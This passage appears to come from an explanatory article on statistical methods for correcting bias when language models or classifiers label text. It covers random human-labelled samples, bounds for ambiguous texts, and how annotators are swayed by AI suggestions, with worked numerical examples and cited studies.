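The removal of disputed texts probably explains part of the conflict. Of the tasks with a known alpha, about three quarters had a perfect score of 1 after this step, and only five scored lower. With so little variation in agreement, even a strong link would have been hard to detect. The two studies also measured different things. Human disagreement helps predict which texts a model will label differently from a person, but a false finding depends on whether the errors are more common in one group. A model could make few mistakes on a clear task but make nearly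 all of them on texts from one party.

### Correcting a total with a random sample

Researchers can measure a classifier's average error by having people label a random sample of the texts. Each text then gets the value

$$\tilde{y}_i = m_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi}\,(h_i - m_i)$$

where $m_i$ is the machine's label (1 for negative and 0 otherwise), $h_i$ is the human label, $\pi$ is the probability that a text enters the sample, and $r_i$ is 1 for sampled texts and 0 for the rest. A text outside the sample simply keeps the machine's label.

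Suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 northern reviews, so that $\pi$ = 0.1. On average, the sample contains 300 negative reviews, of which the classifier missed 30, and 700 others, of which it wrongly flagged 105. A missed review gets the value 0 + (1 − 0)/0.1 = 10, and a wrongly flagged one gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. The sample changes the northern total by (30 − 105)/0.1 = −750, from 3,750 negative reviews to 3,000, which is the correct 30%. In the south, the classifier missed 30 sampled reviews and wrongly flagged 35, so the total changes by −50, from 3,050 to 3,000, which removes the false gap between the regions.

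Values such as 10 and −9 make sense in a total, because each sampled review represents itself and nine others that nobody read, but not as labels for single reviews. The method can therefore correct a percentage, but it can't identify which posts a platform wrongly removed or which essays an exam board marked too low.

The correction has a cost in precision. If people label a random $n$ of a region's $N$ reviews, the standard error (SE) of its corrected share is given by

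$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{N} + \sigma_d^2\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the human labels, which is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the difference between the human and machine labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar formula for when the human-labelled texts form a separate sample. In both formulas, $\sigma_d^2$ equals the classifier's error rate minus the square of its average error, which is 0.135 − 0.075² = 0.129 in the north and 0.065 in the south.

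| Labels used, per region | Average estimate of the gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machine labels | 7 points | 0.67 points |
| 1,000 human labels | 0 points | 2.05 points |
| Both, with the correction | 0 points | 1.47 points |

The correction removes the bias but more than doubles the standard error, so a real gap of three points would reach significance only about half the time. It still requires fewer human labels than using human labels alone, which would take about 1,900 per region for the same precision.

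A poor classifier can make the estimate less precise. If it were wrong on 25% of the reviews, with as many false positives as false negatives, $\sigma_d^2$ would be 0.25. The variance of the human labels is only 0.21, so the company would get a more precise estimate by using those labels alone.

The sample also has to be random. If people checked only the reviews that the classifier flagged as negative, they would find every false alarm but none of the missed complaints, and would report 27% for both regions. They can check difficult texts more often than easy ones, as long as every text has some chance of selection and the formula uses each text's own selection probability for $\pi$.

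### Three methods of correction

For a simple percentage, prediction-powered inference is the calculation above. For a regression, it runs the analysis with machine labels, uses the human-labelled sample to estimate how much those labels shifted the result, and subtracts that shift.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. This method first uses the human-labelled sample to predict the human label from the machine's label and other facts about the text, then applies the same correction to these predictions. In the example, the predictions could reflect that the label "negative" is right 89% of the time in the south but only 72% in the north. Ideal predictions would reduce the standard error of the gap from 1.47 to about 1.38 points. Bad predictions make the result less precise but don't bias it,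 because the sample corrects them too. In tests on 18 tasks, the method had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should.

Misclassification models instead describe how the classifier errs and work backwards. Solving the first equation of this section for the true share gives

$$s = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

For the north, this is (0.375 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.30, the right answer. But the researcher must measure the error rates separately in each region. Pooling the regions would give an average false-alarm rate of 10% and corrected estimates of 25.6% for the south and 34.4% for the north, which would widen the false gap from 7 points to 8.75.

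Dividing by $t - f$ also magnifies any error in the measured rates. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports this problem for a model with a divisor of about 0.44, which more than doubles the errors. In the same paper, however, the misclassification formula had almost no bias when the share of positive cases changed between the human-labelled sample and the new data, whereas the paper's own method was wrong by up to 0.14.

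For example, suppose the company measured the classifier's errors last year, and half of this year's northern reviews are negative. The classifier labels 52.5% of them negative. Subtracting last year's average error of 7.5 points gives 45%, but the formula gives the correct 50%. The formula works only if the classifier still finds 90% of negative reviews and wrongly flags 15% of the others, which might not be true if, say, customers have become more sarcastic.

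TeBlunthuis and colleagues developed a more general model that lets error rates depend on other variables in the analysis. In their simulations, it handled both random and systematic errors, whether the machine's label was the outcome of a regression or one of its predictors. Three existing methods each failed in at least one of these cases. Since the team designed both the method and the simulations, an independent comparison would be more convincing.

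Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for the other two methods in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, using four datasets and labels from BERT and three language models. They compared each corrected regression with one that used expert labels for every text. On average, both methods came closer to this standard than a regression that used only the sampled expert labels, and design-based supervised learning was usually the closest. But on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than either alternative at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

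Baumann and colleagues found less encouraging results when they compared 21 ways of using human labels. When they simply mixed human and machine labels, they still found a difference for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where none existed. Corrections brought this rate close to the intended 5%, but raised the share of real differences that were missed or reversed by as much as 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels gave the lowest overall risk of error on average, about 20%.

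Corrections may still be useful despite this result. An uncorrected analysis misses fewer real differences partly because it reports so many differences, real or not. The test also favoured human labels because no dataset had more than about 10,000 texts, and 1,000 labels could cover up to 70% of the texts whose human labels defined the right answer. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning lost its advantage when nearly every text had an expert label. Correction is likely to be more useful for a company with a million reviews and a good classifier than it was in this test.

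### Texts with no single right label

All these methods assume that each text has one correct label. Nakamura and colleagues propose a different approach for texts where the codebook allows more than one answer. Instead of choosing a label for such texts, they calculate the lowest and highest results that the possible labels allow:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(1-A_i)\,\hat{Y}_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[(1-A_i)\,\hat{Y}_i + A_i\big]$$

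Here $\theta$ is the share of positive texts, $\hat{Y}_i$ is the label of text $i$, and $A_i$ is 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear. If 26% of the reviews in each region are clearly negative and 8% are ambiguous, the negative share in each region is between 26% and 34%, and the gap between the regions could be anywhere from −8 to 8 percentage points.

A million texts are too many for people to check for ambiguity, so the researchers estimate it from disagreement between models and correct the estimate with a random sample that people have checked. Specialists in two fields agreed with each other on 93% of the texts on which the models mostly agreed, but on only 60% of the texts on which the models were split, which supports using disagreement to estimate ambiguity.

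Nakamura and colleagues applied the bounds to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They checked 200 passages from speeches and judged 24 of them ambiguous. One passage called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" without mentioning the Security Council, and the original study's definition didn't settle whether that counted as presenting it as a security issue. Uncorrected machine labels and design-based supervised learning both gave fairly precise estimates of how countries differed. The bounds were much wider, and some defensible ways of labelling the ambiguous passages would have reversed a result.

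The bounds may be too pessimistic for comparing groups. To reach a gap of 8 points in the example, someone would have to call every ambiguous northern review negative and no ambiguous southern one. A codebook that treated the regions alike would do that only if the ambiguous reviews differed in some way. The bounds show how far a result could depend on unclear texts, but a range that includes zero isn't evidence that the groups are the same. The researchers recommend improving the codebook first, because clearer rules narrow the range.

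### Labelling without seeing the machine's answer

The statistical correction depends on the difference between the human and machine labels. Showing people the machine's label and asking them to correct it saves time, but this difference shrinks if they copy the machine.

Suppose that reviewers see the classifier's label and accept half of the mistakes they would have avoided working alone. The sample then reveals only half of the classifier's average error. The corrected shares become 30.25% for the south and 33.75% for the north, leaving a false gap of 3.5 points. The standard error also falls, from 1.47 to 1.15 points, because the human and machine labels now differ less often. The gap is still about three standard errors wide, so it would be statistically significant. The classifier's measured error rate would also halve, so the company would probably think the classifier was more accurate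 than it is.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how strongly people follow labels suggested by GPT-4. They recruited 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, to which annotators could apply any of 20 labels. Five people read each excerpt. Some annotators worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's suggestions.

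| Result for the New York excerpts | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between majority labels and GPT-4's labels | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Overlap when all five people had to agree | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1, judged by the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions. The last two rows come from the version that listed the suggestions as text without saying they came from AI.

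GPT-4's labels did not change, so its higher score came entirely from the change in the human labels. The suggestions could also have changed a study's conclusions. Without them, "basing decisions on data" was the least common of the personal reasons for vaccination, and with them it tied for second place.

Some of this change may have been an improvement, since people choosing from 20 labels will overlook some that fit, and a suggestion can remind them. The experiment had no independent standard for telling good reminders from uncritical copying. But even helpful suggestions make the human labels unsuitable for measuring the model's errors. People who saw suggestions took longer per excerpt, perhaps partly because they also had to rate the suggestions, and they felt more confident in their work.

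These were crowd workers on a difficult task, so Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might be less easily influenced. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), where two annotators judged the emotions in Polish texts. The annotators first corrected labels from the model DeepSeek-V3 on 40 texts, and agreed with it and each other 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without seeing its labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The team therefore showed the labels again for another 160 texts.

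This was a risky way to save time, because 40 texts and two people are too few to rule out a substantial influence. Langner and colleagues also reported that the model agreed with each annotator slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other. If most of the labels came from people who were looking at the model's answers, this agreement is weak evidence of the model's quality.

Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *WhoSaidIt*, a project at the language-learning company Duolingo to infer facts about a speaker from short texts. Annotators labelled the texts before anyone considered the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed some cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, along with a random selection.

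The random selection matters because, when a label can only be yes or no, reviewing only the disagreements between the annotator and the model can raise agreement with the model but never lower it. Any change to a disputed label makes it match the model's, even if the reviewer decides by tossing a coin. Such a review would also miss every mistake the annotator and the model share.

### When people learn the machine's bias

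An annotator who has seen a machine's labels for hundreds of texts may still be influenced by them when its label for the next text is hidden. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied this kind of learning with images instead of text. Fifty people glanced at sets of twelve faces and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

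A new group of people then worked with this classifier. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could change their mind. Before they used the classifier, they had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time. They learned its bias, and the first answers they gave on each trial, before seeing the classifier's, rose to 56% "sad" on average and 61% by the final round.

People who worked with other people's answers showed no such change. This was partly because those answers were less biased, but the label "AI" also had an effect. When the classifier disagreed with them, people changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI and 17% of the time if they thought it was a person.

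Noise in the labels seems to have made the classifier exaggerate the bias. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced that bias, but it answered "sad" every time when they trained it on random labels with the same bias. Unclear texts can make a text classifier exaggerate a bias in the same way.

Learning from a machine can also be useful. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an accurate algorithm, and they became biased when they worked with a biased one. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them about equally.

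The size of these effects may not carry over to text, because judging a face for half a second is very different from reading a review with a codebook to hand. The experiments still suggest a risk for organisations that retrain their classifiers. Moderators who spend months correcting a model's labels may start to judge text as the model does, and a new model trained on their decisions would then have the same bias. It is safer to have a model's errors measured by people who have not worked with it.

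### When the human labels are wrong

Even independent labels can share a bias, such as when most annotators misread a dialect. Suppose the people who label the sample also misunderstand the northern turn of phrase, and call 10% of the harmless northern reviews negative. They then label 37% of the northern reviews and 30% of the southern reviews negative. The correction changes the machine's figure for the north from 37.5% to 37%, so even after a human check the company reports the same false gap as before, 7 points.

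Chew and Williams (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and an expert gives final labels to a random part of it. The method uses the expert's labels to correct the annotators' labels, and uses the corrected sample to correct the machine's labels. In the example, an expert who reread 200 of the 1,000 northern reviews would on average find 14 that the annotators had wrongly called negative. That is equivalent to 70 in 1,000, and subtracting them from the negative count brings the northern share back to 30%.

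The annotators' labels still help to predict how the expert would label the remaining texts. In simulations, some of which used real comments by Wikipedia editors, using both sets of labels reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's alone. The gain depends on the annotators' labels containing some information about the expert's.

Chew and Williams describe the target of their method as the label the expert procedure would assign, which may differ from the objective truth. An expert who knows the northern phrase would remove the false gap, but if the expert also misreads the phrase, the gap will remain and the calculation will not reveal the mistake.
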